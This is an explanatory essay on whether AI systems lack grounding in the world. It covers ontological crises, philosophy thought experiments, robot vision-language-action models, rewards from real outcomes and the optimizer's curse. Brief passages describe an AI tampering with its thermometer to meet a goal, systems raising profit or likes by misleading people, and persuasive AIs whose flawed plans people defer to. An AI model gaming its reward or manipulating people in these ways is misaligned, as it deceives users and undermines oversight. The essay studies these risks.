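A system may have a goal that makes sense only within its current world model, and then learn that the model is wrong. Peter de Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An ontology is the set of things and states that a system's world model contains.

In De Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells in a row, and its goal is to stand in the cell at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. Its goal gives a value to each of the original four cells, but none of those is simply the same cell as one of the five.

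De Blanc's solution is to translate between the two pictures. A program searches for the translation that lets each picture predict, as accurately as possible, how the agent moves and what it sees in the other. The translation gives the probability that each new cell corresponds to each old one, and the value of a new cell is then

V(new cell) = Σ P(old cell | new cell) × U(old cell),

where U is the value under the original goal. The last column below shows what the same translation would do with a different goal, standing in the third old cell.

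| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Value if the goal was cell 4 | Value if the goal was cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal still works, and the agent goes to the right-hand end. The other goal becomes ambiguous, because "third from the left" and "next to the right-hand end" described the same cell in the old corridor but describe different cells in the new one. The translation picks the cell next to the end, but whoever set the goal might have meant the third from the left, and nothing in the old picture distinguishes the two.

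De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. A more realistic case is a system that has to keep a room at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects, it has to work out what its goal now means. The designer could avoid this problem by defining the goal in terms of the system's inputs, but the system could then achieve the goal by interfering with the thermometer.

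Grounding can help with this problem. Many 18th-century scientists thought heat was a fluid called caloric, a theory later scientists abandoned. Cooks who wanted to keep soup hot didn't need a new goal, because their concept of hot soup depended more on steam and burnt tongues than on any theory of heat. Current language models also receive most of their goals in everyday words, which they can reinterpret much as people do.

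That doesn't help if nothing in the new picture corresponds to the goal. People who have spent their lives trying to save their souls, and then stop believing in souls, also have an ontological crisis. De Blanc suggests studying how people resolve such crises. Carlsmith suspects that there is sometimes no true answer to whether an old concept still applies, and that it depends partly on whether people are inclined to keep using it.

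### Mary and the tomato

In 1982, the philosopher Frank Jackson described a scientist called Mary, who has lived all her life in a black-and-white room. From books and a black-and-white television she has learned every physical fact about colour vision. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson argued that she learns something new, what it is like to see red, so the physical facts can't be all the facts. David Lewis and others replied that she gains an ability to recognise and imagine red rather than learning a new fact. Jackson later gave up the argument.

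Whichever side is right, Mary made no mistakes about wavelengths, eyes or tomatoes while she was in the room, so lacking an experience doesn't by itself make someone's beliefs false. But language models have far less information than Mary. They have to fill the gaps by inference, and can infer wrongly, as some blind people did about polar bears.

Mistakes about pain could do more harm. Suppose a system reasons that pain is a signal of damage, that a signal matters only for what it helps to prevent, and that pain that doesn't warn of damage is therefore harmless. Anyone with chronic back pain can tell that the conclusion is false, even without knowing which step is wrong.

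*Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post by the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog that the research organisation Forethought published in July 2026, considers whether an AI that can't feel pain might fail to see why pain is bad. The post offers two answers. First, models learn human judgments from text, and current models do agree that pointless, intense pain is bad. This helps as long as the system trusts those judgments more than its own clever arguments. Second, developers could build conscious AIs for moral questions. But they would need a way to tell whether they had succeeded, and they might have to create beings that suffer to find out whether suffering is bad.

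People also reason badly about pain that isn't theirs. Until the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborns with little or no anaesthesia, partly because many doctors believed that newborns hardly felt pain.

### Is the world real?

Hilary Putnam imagined a brain that has always been in a vat, connected to a computer that gives it the illusion of an ordinary life. Putnam argued that such a brain could not truthfully think "I am a brain in a vat":

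1. A word refers to a thing only if the right kind of causal connection links the speaker to it.
2. The brain has no such connection to real vats, only to the computer's signals.
3. Its word "vat" therefore refers at most to something in the illusion, such as the signals that make it seem to see a vat.
4. The brain isn't in a vat of that kind, so its thought is false.

The thought is also false for anyone who is not a brain in a vat, so Putnam concluded that it is false for everybody who thinks it.

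A language model can't use Putnam's argument to prove that it isn't in a simulation. If its words get their reference from human text, then its word "simulation" comes from people who build simulations, and "I am in a simulation" can be true. Andon Labs' copied agent was wrong when it claimed to be running a real store. The model is more like a person whose brain was put in a vat last night. That person learned the word "vat" from real vats, and philosophers have long pointed out that Putnam's argument doesn't cover this case.

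Better senses wouldn't settle the question, since the brain in Putnam's vat seems to see and hear everything that an ordinary person does. People can't prove that their world is real either, but nobody has good evidence that people are being put in vats. Developers, however, regularly test AI systems in invented situations, so a model has practical reasons to take seriously the possibility that its situation isn't real.

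### Philosophy that only looks good

In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai doubts that people can reliably spot these errors, which makes the errors more worrying. Early image generators often drew hands with four or six fingers. Developers could expect to fix this because people can easily see the mistake and can photograph more real hands if a model needs examples. Philosophical errors are harder to fix because good examples of philosophy are scarce and slow to produce, and it is hard to tell how well a model is doing.

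Training on people's judgments could even make things worse. Suppose a model writes 100 arguments, of which 20 are sound, and reviewers approve 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones. They approve 18 sound arguments and 24 unsound ones, so 43% of the approved arguments are sound. If training then makes the unsound arguments more persuasive, so that reviewers approve 80% of them, the number of approved arguments rises from 42 to 82. The model appears to have improved a lot, but the share of approved arguments that are sound has fallen to 22%.

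One reader objected that people would notice if an AI was bad at philosophy and wouldn't hand power to it. Dai replied that developers may optimise AIs for persuasion, and that people won't know how to resist bad arguments designed to manipulate them. In a January 2026 reply to Carlsmith, Dai added that much of human philosophy must be wrong, since philosophers disagree so widely, and that an AI might look competent while lacking important parts of it. Dai did see a narrow way out if the AIs themselves recognise that they are bad at philosophy and understand the implications.

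Current models' philosophical ability is hard to judge. In *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, Noichl describes informally trying models such as GPT-4o and Claude Opus in 2024 and finding that they struggled to apply arguments in new contexts and filled their debates with clichés. Noichl also complained that models couldn't reliably name the European countries beginning with Q. There are none, as a newer model, o1-preview, pointed out when Noichl gave it the essay to check for typing errors. Bentham's Bulldog ranks today's models above most undergraduates and below PhD students. These are impressions rather than test scores, and anyone who wrote a test would have to decide which answers to hard philosophical questions were correct.

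### Testing the optimistic case

Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could, in principle, build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. Some steps in the argument are stronger than others.

If philosophy is mostly a priori, meaning that people can do it by thinking, without experiments, then AI systems could make progress quickly, and a lack of cameras or hands would matter less. But they would also lack the corrections that experiments provide, so their fast progress might not be accurate. A reader on Forethought's site disputes the premise that philosophy is mostly a priori. Bentham's Bulldog mentions our knowledge that stars continue to exist after they pass out of the observable universe. The reader points out that nobody learned this by pure reasoning. People believe it because physics explains why there is an edge to what we can see,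 and physicists had to observe a great deal to learn that. Many ethical questions also depend on facts, such as whether lobsters feel pain. The argument therefore works better for logic and decision theory than for ethics.

**Models inherit human intuitions.** Evidence from current models supports this. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* describes human-like behaviour as the default result of training, not something developers have to add. *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that heavy reinforcement learning on checkable answers is very unlike human learning, so a model may end up seeming human without resembling a person underneath. The optimistic argument also has an internal tension. Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs to keep people's intuitions about pain but expects them to lose human biases, such as our neglect of large numbers. Deciding which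 intuitions are insights and which are biases is itself a philosophical question.

**Good methods carry over.** Bentham's Bulldog credits the researcher Carl Shulman with a plan to train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. Developers would test the systems on checkable questions in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then trust the best performer's answers about ethics.

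A system that does best on one kind of question may not do best on another. In physics, a system that discards intuitions whenever they conflict with a simpler theory could do very well, because people's intuitions about motion are poor. In ethics, the same habit might lead it to accept that we should kill one person to harvest organs for five. Similarly, in the orbit experiments, the network that best predicted planets' positions was not the one that best represented force. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the right methods might differ between fields, but thinks the plan is about the best we can do. A commenter suggests also asking whether each system's basic standards of reasoning are plausible in themselves. That would be sensible, though people would again have to judge philosophy directly.

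If people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce, philosophers could train AIs slightly better than themselves, which could train better ones in turn. Many people can see that Derek Parfit was a great philosopher without being able to write his books, but they had decades of other philosophers' criticism to help them. In Bean and colleagues' medical trial, people were hardly better than chance at picking out a chatbot's correct suggestions. Small risks of failure would also add up. If each generation had a 95% chance of passing on sound standards, those standards would have about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of surviving ten generations.

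Bentham's Bulldog proposes using several of these methods and trusting the answers they agree on. Agreement is good evidence when the methods fail for different reasons. But the 21 models that Chlapanis and colleagues tested resembled each other much more than they resembled people, so several AIs could agree on a view about pain or honesty because they learned the same mistake.

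## Does training on images, robots and real outcomes supply grounding?

If several AI models share a mistake because they learned from the same text, consulting more models trained on that text won't help. A model that learned partly from something else might not share the mistake. Developers have supplemented text with images and video, robot bodies, rewards that depend on real outcomes, and tools such as web search. These additions provide different kinds of grounding, and researchers have measured some of the benefits much better than others.

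### Matching pictures to captions

One way to connect words with images is contrastive training, which OpenAI used for its model CLIP in 2021. One network turns photographs into vectors and another does the same for captions. Training makes each photograph's vector more similar to that of its own caption and less similar to those of other captions. If a photograph has a similarity score of s₁ with its own caption and s₂ and s₃ with two others, the penalty is

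−ln[exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃))].

Suppose a photograph of smoking oil scores 3 with "oil smoking in a pan", 1 with "a clean pan" and 0 with "a bicycle". The network then gives the right caption a probability of 0.84, and the penalty is 0.17.

Training CLIP to match captions to pictures links the word "smoking" to how smoke looks, which Coelho Mollo and Millière count as a very limited form of sensorimotor grounding. They deny that it gives CLIP referential grounding, because the training rewards correct matches and not getting facts about the world right. For example, a photograph of stage smoke with the caption "kitchen fire" would count as a correct match. Their view may be too strict, since they allow that predicting Othello moves can lead a network to track the board, and matching captions to millions of photographs might similarly lead one to track the objects in them.

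Images seem to help with sensory knowledge, since GPT-4, which had also learned from images, gave the most human-like sensory ratings in Xu, Peng and colleagues' study. Video adds the order of events. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that Google's model for reasoning about physical scenes finds the moment an event happens with 91.3% accuracy. But a camera records only what is visible, and a cast iron pan looks much the same at 20 °C and 200 °C.

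### A language model with a borrowed body

Coelho Mollo and Millière claim more generally that neither multiple senses nor a body is necessary or sufficient for referential grounding. They think a body isn't necessary because training for accuracy can give a text-only model states that are about the world. To show that a body isn't sufficient, they use the example of SayCan, a 2022 Google system that attached a language model to a robot.

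SayCan's robot had a fixed list of skills, such as finding an apple or picking up a sponge, which it had learned separately. To choose the next one, the system calculated for each skill

score = P(the skill is a sensible next step) × P(the robot can do it from here).

The language model supplied the first probability, and a separately trained network that used the robot's camera supplied the second. Suppose somebody spills a drink and asks for help. The language model might give "pick up the vacuum cleaner" 0.5 and "pick up the sponge" 0.3. If no vacuum cleaner is in view, the second network might give those skills 0.02 and 0.8. Multiplying the probabilities gives scores of 0.01 and 0.24, so the robot chooses the sponge.

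The language model would produce the same 0.5 and 0.3 without a robot. If the robot drops the sponge, nothing in the language model changes, because its developers didn't train it on the robot's successes and failures. Connecting the model to a robot therefore doesn't change what its words refer to, which makes a convincing case that a body isn't sufficient for grounding.

However, the combined system makes better decisions than the language model alone. A manager built like SayCan might not have ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, because the second network would have given "fry an egg" a very low probability. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the states that are about things in such a system belong to the language model, a planning component or the whole loop. People who only want good decisions can often leave that question open and test the whole system.

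Having a body can affect whether an AI system's words refer to things, if training connects the body to the words. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an agent in a virtual room that looked at an unfamiliar object and was told its name, such as "dax". Later it had to pick up the dax, and its training rewarded it for succeeding. They have little doubt that the agent's word "dax" refers to the object, even though the object is virtual.

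### How one model learns to see and move

Lee (2026) explains in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* that Google's PaLM-E model controlled robots by writing commands in English for a smaller model to carry out. In 2023 its successor, RT-2, combined the two roles by producing the robot's movements itself, as strings of numbers such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217". Three of these numbers set the position of the gripper, three set its angle and one set how far it opened. To teach RT-2 to produce these movements, people operated 13 robots by remote control for 17 months and recorded more than 130,000 attempts at tasks such as opening drawers.

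RT-2, a vision-language-action model (VLA), could move a Coke can to a photograph of Taylor Swift, although Swift had never appeared in the robot data. The model had learned from the internet what she looks like and could use that to guide an arm.

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a recent VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. Its training works roughly like this:

1. The developers start with Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion parameters that has already learned from text and images.
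2. They collect recordings from many kinds of robots. Each contains camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and the commands that moved it. Most VLAs learn mainly from skilled human operators, but π0.7 also learns from clumsy attempts, failures and earlier models' own attempts, as well as from videos of people and material from the web.
3. They label the recordings with the task, the current step, the speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and whether the robot made a mistake.
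4. They train the model to predict the next 50 commands from the images, joint positions and labels. It learns this in two forms. The original network predicts commands as tokens, much as it predicts words, while a smaller network of 860 million parameters reads its activity and produces smooth movements.
5. When people use the robot, they ask for quality 5 and no mistakes. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands and then plans again from new images. Most of the robots run at 50 commands per second, so they replan at least every half second.

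In step 4, training adjusts the parameters to increase

ln P(recorded commands | images, joint positions, labels).

This is the same kind of target as in text prediction, with an operator's movements in place of a writer's words. A state that tracks a cup's position lowers the penalty because the operator reached for the cup, so a VLA trained only on operators' demonstrations still learns from records of other people's actions. Coelho Mollo and Millière think VLAs develop some internal states because those states help the robot change the world in the intended way, which isn't quite what this formula rewards.

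Training on recordings of earlier models' attempts brings π0.7 closer to grounding through interaction. Some of these recordings came from models that had practised making espresso, folding laundry or building boxes through reinforcement learning. When Ai and colleagues left the robots' own attempts out of the training data, performance on these tasks fell. As the researchers added lower-quality recordings of laundry folding, a version trained with the labels kept improving, while a version trained without them could get worse. Labelled failures were also useful in the padlock experiment.

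### What happens on unfamiliar tasks

Ai and colleagues report that π0.7's success rate is often above 90% on tasks from its training, and 60% to 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot.

In one test, π0.7 folded a T-shirt with a pair of large industrial arms. Its training data included laundry folding by smaller robots but none by these arms. Ten experienced human operators, with an average of 375 hours of practice on various robots, also tried the task with these arms for the first time. They succeeded 80.6% of the time and the model 80%. The model also used a different technique from operators of the smaller robots, who usually tilted the gripper to pin the cloth to the table. It lowered the large arms' grippers straight down, which suited those arms better.

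It is hard to tell how new such tasks are to the model. Physical Intelligence collected no robot data on cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, but similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in data from outside the company. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that with so much varied data, they can't be certain which tasks the model has effectively seen before. The air fryer task was too long for the robot to do from a single request, so a person had to give it an instruction for each step, such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then used those instructions to train a planner that could guide the robot instead.

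In another test, Ai and colleagues asked the robot to reverse what its training data showed, where dishes always went into a bin for dirty dishes and rubbish went into the trash. A model can predict every command in those recordings while ignoring the instruction, because the instruction never varies. Earlier models struggled with the reversed task, while π0.7 did much better. Robots evidently need varied data as well as a lot of it, since removing the most varied fifth of the robot data hurt performance on new tasks much more than removing a random fifth.

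Other companies report fast progress. On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind released a new VLA, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls the company's most capable. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), success rates rose from the previous model's 0% to 93% at closing a toolbox, from 29% to 75% at taking down a hanging cup, and from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports a 96% success rate at sorting metal brackets in working Mercedes-Benz factories, where a second model kept track of the overall job. DeepMind hasn't disclosed the number of trials. If the 96% applies to each container of parts, a robot that fills 500 containers would get about 20 wrong.

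Some robots can now attempt a task after seeing it once. Li Yuan's *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* (2026) describes GEN-1.5, a model from the company Generalist that needs only a 3 to 12 second demonstration, with no change to its parameters. One robot had learned to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, and when researchers took the brush away, it used a banana instead. When given a dustpan, it pushed the blocks onto the pan with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl. Generalist compares the demonstration to reminding the model of something it can almost do already, so most of the skill must come from earlier training.

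Training on robot data still has clear limits. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids*, reports that the July version of Gemini Robotics could adapt to a new robot body within hours but was slow and clumsy at the most fiddly tasks. In October, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) invited customers to fine-tune the company's models on data from their own robots, which suggests general training is often not enough for practical work.

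These tests measure movement, so they are good evidence of sensorimotor grounding, but they don't show whether a model that has learned to handle pans gives better advice about them.

### Picturing the next few seconds

Some systems learn to predict images of the future. π0.7 can use such a system, a separate network with 14 billion parameters that began as a general image generator. Given the current camera images and an instruction such as "open the fridge door", the network generates a picture of what the cameras should show once the robot has carried out the instruction. π0.7 then computes which movements lead from the present scene to the one in the picture. The network generates a new picture when the instruction changes or after four seconds.

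The pictures helped the large arms fold laundry. They were essential when Ai and colleagues trained the robot only to move food from the fridge to the microwave, then asked it to do the reverse. The image generator learned from a huge variety of web images, so it can depict a result the robot has never produced.

Ai and colleagues call this network a world model, but it does less than the term usually implies. It shows the intended result of a step but doesn't predict what would happen if the gripper slipped. To compare two ways of lifting a full pan, a robot needs predictions that depend on its own movements.

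Ordinary video provides little training for that, because it doesn't record the commands behind each movement. *NeuroAI Lab's Robot Capabilities as Probabilistic Inference over Next Token Prediction* presents PsiBorg, a model that learns first from internet video and then from robot recordings that include actions. The same network can simulate a scene, choose an action or estimate how long a goal will take to reach. The lab has shown demonstrations but hasn't yet released its paper, code or model. Long predictions will probably be difficult for any such system, as they were for two of the camera-based systems that Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested.

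### Rewards from the environment

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes the best-known case for learning from outcomes. David Silver led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning. They object that human reviewers usually reward an AI system's answer before anyone has acted on it. For example, a reviewer might approve a cake recipe because it looks right. In Silver and Sutton's terminology, a grounded reward could also come from a person, but it would measure a consequence of using the recipe, such as whether the person who baked the cake found it tasty.

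Silver and Sutton argue that reviewers also limit what a system can learn, because it can't discover a strategy that reviewers fail to appreciate. A system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits. People moved on from such ideas by testing them against the world, and Silver and Sutton expect AI systems to need the same kind of contact with it.

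They propose four changes:

- Systems would learn continuously over months or years, instead of starting afresh with each conversation.
- They would act through computers, sensors and laboratory equipment as well as through conversation.
- Their rewards would come from measured effects, such as exam results or carbon dioxide levels.
- They would plan with a world model that predicts the effects of their own actions.

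The reward would also adapt to each user. If someone asks to get fitter, a network might combine several measurements into a reward such as

r = w₁ × sleep + w₂ × steps − w₃ × resting heart rate,

and then adjust the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ when the user reports being satisfied or dissatisfied. A small amount of human feedback would thereby guide a large amount of automatic learning.

Measured rewards would also help determine whether a model's states track air pressure or only a judge's beliefs about it. If the reward depended on the measured temperature of water boiling on a mountain, the judge's beliefs wouldn't affect it, although the model might still learn to track the thermometer's reading instead of the water's actual temperature.

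Silver and Sutton's main evidence is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by trying out steps in proof-checking software. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This shows that a system can go far beyond its human examples when software can check its answers, but it is much weaker evidence about health or education, where no software can do that.

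Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue a purer form of the idea. Its investors Huang and Lin say in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that it aims to build a system that learns everything from its own experience, without first training on human data. It has not yet done so. π0.7, by contrast, learns from robots' experience but starts with a model trained on text and images, and the Taylor Swift test suggests how useful that start can be. *Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that Silver and Sutton neglect one of the main ways people learn, which is from other people through language. For example, people can learn by reading that water makes an oil fire explode, without having to try it.

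### Search and tools

A model can also get information while somebody is using it. With web search, the model writes a query and software adds the results to its input. This epistemic grounding works well for particular facts, such as the date for Gemini or the cost of stock for Claudius. But the results can repeat mistakes that the model learned from similar text in training.

A model that runs code receives the result of its own action. If it predicts that a program will take two seconds, running the program may show that it takes forty. Silver and Sutton regard this kind of feedback as an early step towards learning from experience.

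What a model learns this way usually disappears when the conversation ends, because its parameters don't change. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that even such temporary learning can sometimes supply referential grounding. In one experiment, researchers showed a model several colour words with the numbers that screens use to display those colours, then asked it to give the numbers for other colour words. Its answers could be right or wrong about colours, so during the task its success depended on something outside language. But a business agent that finds that opening early is profitable will need to keep a note of it, or it may have to discover it again.

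### Late results and bad rewards

Outcomes are most useful for learning when they arrive quickly. A programming agent can run thousands of tests in a day, while a government that changes how schools teach reading may wait 20 years to see the effect on pupils' earnings. By then, changes in the economy will have affected those earnings too.

Medical outcomes are also noisy. Suppose a treatment reduces the death rate from 10% to 8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this by the usual statistical standard, a trial needs about 3,200 patients in each group. A medical assistant that only observed the outcomes of its own patients would need at least that many, and would also have to account for those who ignore its advice.

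A reasonable reward can teach an AI system to give advice whose harm appears only later. Suppose an assistant advises someone with frequent headaches, and its reward is how much less pain the person reports an hour later. It will learn to recommend painkillers, which work within the hour. But taking painkillers on most days can cause headaches. Adding a penalty for later headaches helps only if training gives later rewards enough weight. Reinforcement learning typically multiplies a reward t days away by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.9, headaches in 60 days count for 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2% of their full weight. With γ = 0.99 they count for 55%, but the learning algorithm then has to determine which of 60 days' advice caused them.

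Silver and Sutton would let the user's feedback correct a bad reward. That works when the user notices the problem, but here the user probably welcomes every painkiller. *Experience Is More Than Reward* argues more generally that feedback can make a system better at pursuing a flawed objective. Silver and Sutton's list of possible rewards includes profit and likes, both of which a system could increase by misleading people.

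Simulations can speed up slow outcomes and make dangerous ones harmless. Silver and Sutton credit them with great successes at chess, Go and video games, but note that those successes didn't extend to open-ended problems in the real world. Simulated patients also poorly predicted how real people would use medical chatbots. A system that practises in a simulation learns the simulation's rules, including any that its designers got wrong. If water put out oil fires in a simulated kitchen, a robot that trained there would learn to throw water on them, and more practice there would reinforce the mistake.

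## Would a superintelligent system without grounding be especially prone to error?

If a robot learned from a faulty simulation to throw water on burning oil, people would discover the mistake the first time it tried this in a real kitchen. They might take much longer to discover a mistake by a superintelligent system, an AI that outperforms the best human experts in nearly every intellectual field. Such a system might have learned mostly from text, mathematics and code, with little experience of acting in the world.

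To say that it would be especially prone to error could mean that

- it would make mistakes more often than human experts, or than an equally capable system with better grounding;
- its mistakes would cost more; or
- people would find its mistakes harder to notice.

Any of these could be true without the others. Airline pilots cause fewer crashes than motorists, for example, but a single plane crash can kill hundreds of people.

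### An argument for concern

The argument has four premises:

1. A system's ability can grow enormously on text and checkable domains alone, so it could become superintelligent while its grounding elsewhere stayed weak.
2. A system that searches harder for good plans finds more plans that look good only because its world model is wrong.
3. A system that reasons more persuasively can make a better case for a bad plan.
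4. People defer to a system that is usually right.

If all four are true, the system will sometimes choose a plan because of its own mistake, defend the plan well, and have people carry it out. This could happen even if the system's only goal is to help. But people defer to the system because its mistakes are rare, so the argument gives more reason to expect serious, hidden mistakes than frequent ones.

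### How far can ability grow without contact with the world?

Mathematics provides the best evidence that ability can grow this way. In June 2026, Howlett's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (2026) reported that the best model had solved six or seven of ten research-level problems. In November, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), the proof extends to a more general version of the hypothesis, and a separate proof of that version, made without AI, appeared the same day.

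Models have done much worse at ordinary work. The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) reports that popular models scored below 25% in July when researchers at the University of California, Berkeley tested them on job tasks from more than 50 industries.

Weak grounding could explain this contrast, but there are other explanations. Office tasks may involve many steps and vague instructions, and software often can't check the results, so developers have had fewer ways to train models on them. Developers could test these explanations by giving a model much more practice at office tasks without any new images or robot data. If its scores rose to the level of professionals, its main problem would have been a lack of practice.

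The computer scientist Erik Larson argues in *The Top 5 Misconceptions About AI Right Now* (2026) that scale can't replace contact with the world. He says training data records human activity that other people have already interpreted, so a model inherits their contact with reality and has none of its own. Infants learn about support and containment from relatively little data because they act, fail and adjust. Larson says models lack "reference stabilization", the ability to keep a symbol attached to the same thing as circumstances change and to revise the link after acting.

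Larson is right that more data of the same kind can't supply information that none of it contains. Larger models were also no better than smaller ones at listing human-like properties of abstract words. But they were much better at rating those words, and text contains much information about the physical world. As practical evidence, Larson claims that robots and self-driving cars don't work. That claim is too strong, since driverless taxis have carried paying passengers for years.

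Larson also predicts that models will do worse on slightly unfamiliar physical problems, such as a container with an unusual opening. This prediction is useful because researchers can test it. The main argument is about reference, though, and a system whose words refer to nothing could still give accurate answers.

### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

The premise about search has a mathematical basis. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who always choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than they estimated, even if their estimates are right on average.

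Suppose a system compares several plans. Each has a true value μ and an estimated value V, which may be too high or too low but is right on average. The system chooses plan c, which has the highest estimate, while plan b is truly the best. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives the proof in one line:

V(c) − μ(c) ≥ V(c) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b).

The first step holds because b is truly at least as good as c, and the second holds because c has the highest estimate. The last expression is the error in a single estimate, which averages zero. The first expression is the system's disappointment, which is at least as large as the last expression, so its average must be zero or more.

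In the simplest case, every plan has a true value of 0 and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Smith and Winkler calculated the figures below for 3 and 10 plans. The last two rows use a formula from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, in which the highest of n estimates averages approximately (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴.

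| Plans compared | Average estimate for the best-looking plan | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 0 |

The system hasn't made a bad choice here, because all the plans are equally good. It just expects too much.

When plans differ in true value, searching through more of them usually helps. Suppose the true values and the errors in estimating them both have a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking of 10 plans then appears to be worth about 2.2 and is really worth about 1.1, while the best-looking of 1,000 appears to be worth about 4.6 and is really worth about 2.3. The larger search roughly doubles both the real value of the chosen plan and the amount by which it is overestimated.

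Large differences between plans also make the best one easier to identify. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives revised figures for a choice among three plans. If the plans' true values are 1 apart, the chooser picks the best plan 73% of the time, and the chosen plan falls short of its estimated value by 0.54 on average. If they are 3 apart, the figures are 98% and 0.07.

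Search does more damage when some estimates are much less reliable than others. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gave an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box was accurately labeled 50. The other nine each contained 45 coins, but each label was off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and one of them read 60. Someone who trusted the labels would have taken that box and gotten 45 coins instead of 50.

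If a system is weakly grounded, its estimates might be accurate for plans that people have often tried and described, but poor for plans that nobody has tried. A wide search includes many untried plans, so the plan the system rates highest may be one it has badly misjudged.

For example, suppose a system has to find the best way to clean a restaurant kitchen, and in its world model the cleaning power of two products adds up. If it evaluates 50 products one at a time, this mistake makes no difference. If it also evaluates all 1,225 pairs, bleach with an acidic limescale remover may rank highest, although the mixture gives off poisonous chlorine gas. Current language models can identify that danger because people have written many warnings about it. They would have to work out the danger of a new chemical without such warnings.

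Errors that affect every plan equally do less harm. Smith and Winkler point out that the estimates for several ways to develop an oil field may all depend on the same guess about how much oil it holds. If the guess is too high, every plan looks too good. The best plan still tends to come first, but the system might be wrong to drill at all.

### Discounting results that look too good

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior, meaning what the chooser already believed about plans of that kind. If both the true values and the errors are roughly normally distributed, the corrected estimate is

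m + w(V − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Here m is the average true value of such plans, τ is how much their true values vary, and σ is the typical size of the estimation error. The less reliable an estimate is, the closer it moves to the average.

The dice in the coin example produce errors with a standard deviation of about 8.2. Suppose somebody has opened many similar boxes and found that they contain 47 coins on average, with a standard deviation of 3. Then w is about 0.12, and the estimate for the box labeled 60 shrinks to about 48.5. The estimate for the box accurately labeled 50 stays at 50, so this person takes the right box.

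The correction fails if the prior is badly wrong. A person who thought the number of coins varied with a standard deviation of 20 would use a w of about 0.86, shrink the label of 60 only to about 58, and still take the wrong box. Underestimating the errors in the labels would have the same effect.

Ben-Haim asks where the method's probabilities come from. In the coin example, they come from opening boxes. A system that has only read about plans has to rely on what people chose to write down, and people may write more about surprising successes than about ordinary failures. The system could correct for this bias only if it knew how large the bias was.

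Commenters on the LessWrong post disagreed about whether a superintelligence would avoid the problem. One hoped it would be better at judging how much to trust its own estimates. Another expected the problem to be just as serious, because the universe will always be more complicated than any model of it. Both could be right, since a system can be much better than people at estimating its errors and still make errors it had no reason to expect.

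### Testing a plan before using it

A superintelligent system could also look for evidence. In the simplest case above, the best-looking of 1,000 plans appeared to be worth 3.24. A new, independent test of that plan would give 0 on average, so even one test would usually reveal most of the overestimate.

The test has to be independent of whatever caused the original error. If the system simulates the two cleaning products again with the same world model, it will get the same wrong answer, but if it asks somebody to mix a few drops under a laboratory hood, it will learn about the gas. Grounding through interaction can therefore happen after deployment. A system could start with a poor model of chemistry and improve it with well-chosen experiments, probably faster than a human chemist could.

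However, the system will run a test only if it judges the test worthwhile. Suppose a £1,000 test would reveal a fault that would otherwise cost £500,000. If the chance of the fault is 1%, the test prevents an average loss of £5,000 and is worth doing. If the system wrongly puts the chance at 0.1%, it calculates an average saving of only £500 and skips the test. Developers could reduce this danger by requiring tests of any unusual plan, however confident the system is.

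A sensible testing policy would also miss some mistakes. Some results arrive too late to help, nobody can safely test a plan that might cause an irreversible disaster, and there may be no experiment that can test a philosophical claim.

### Forecasting real events

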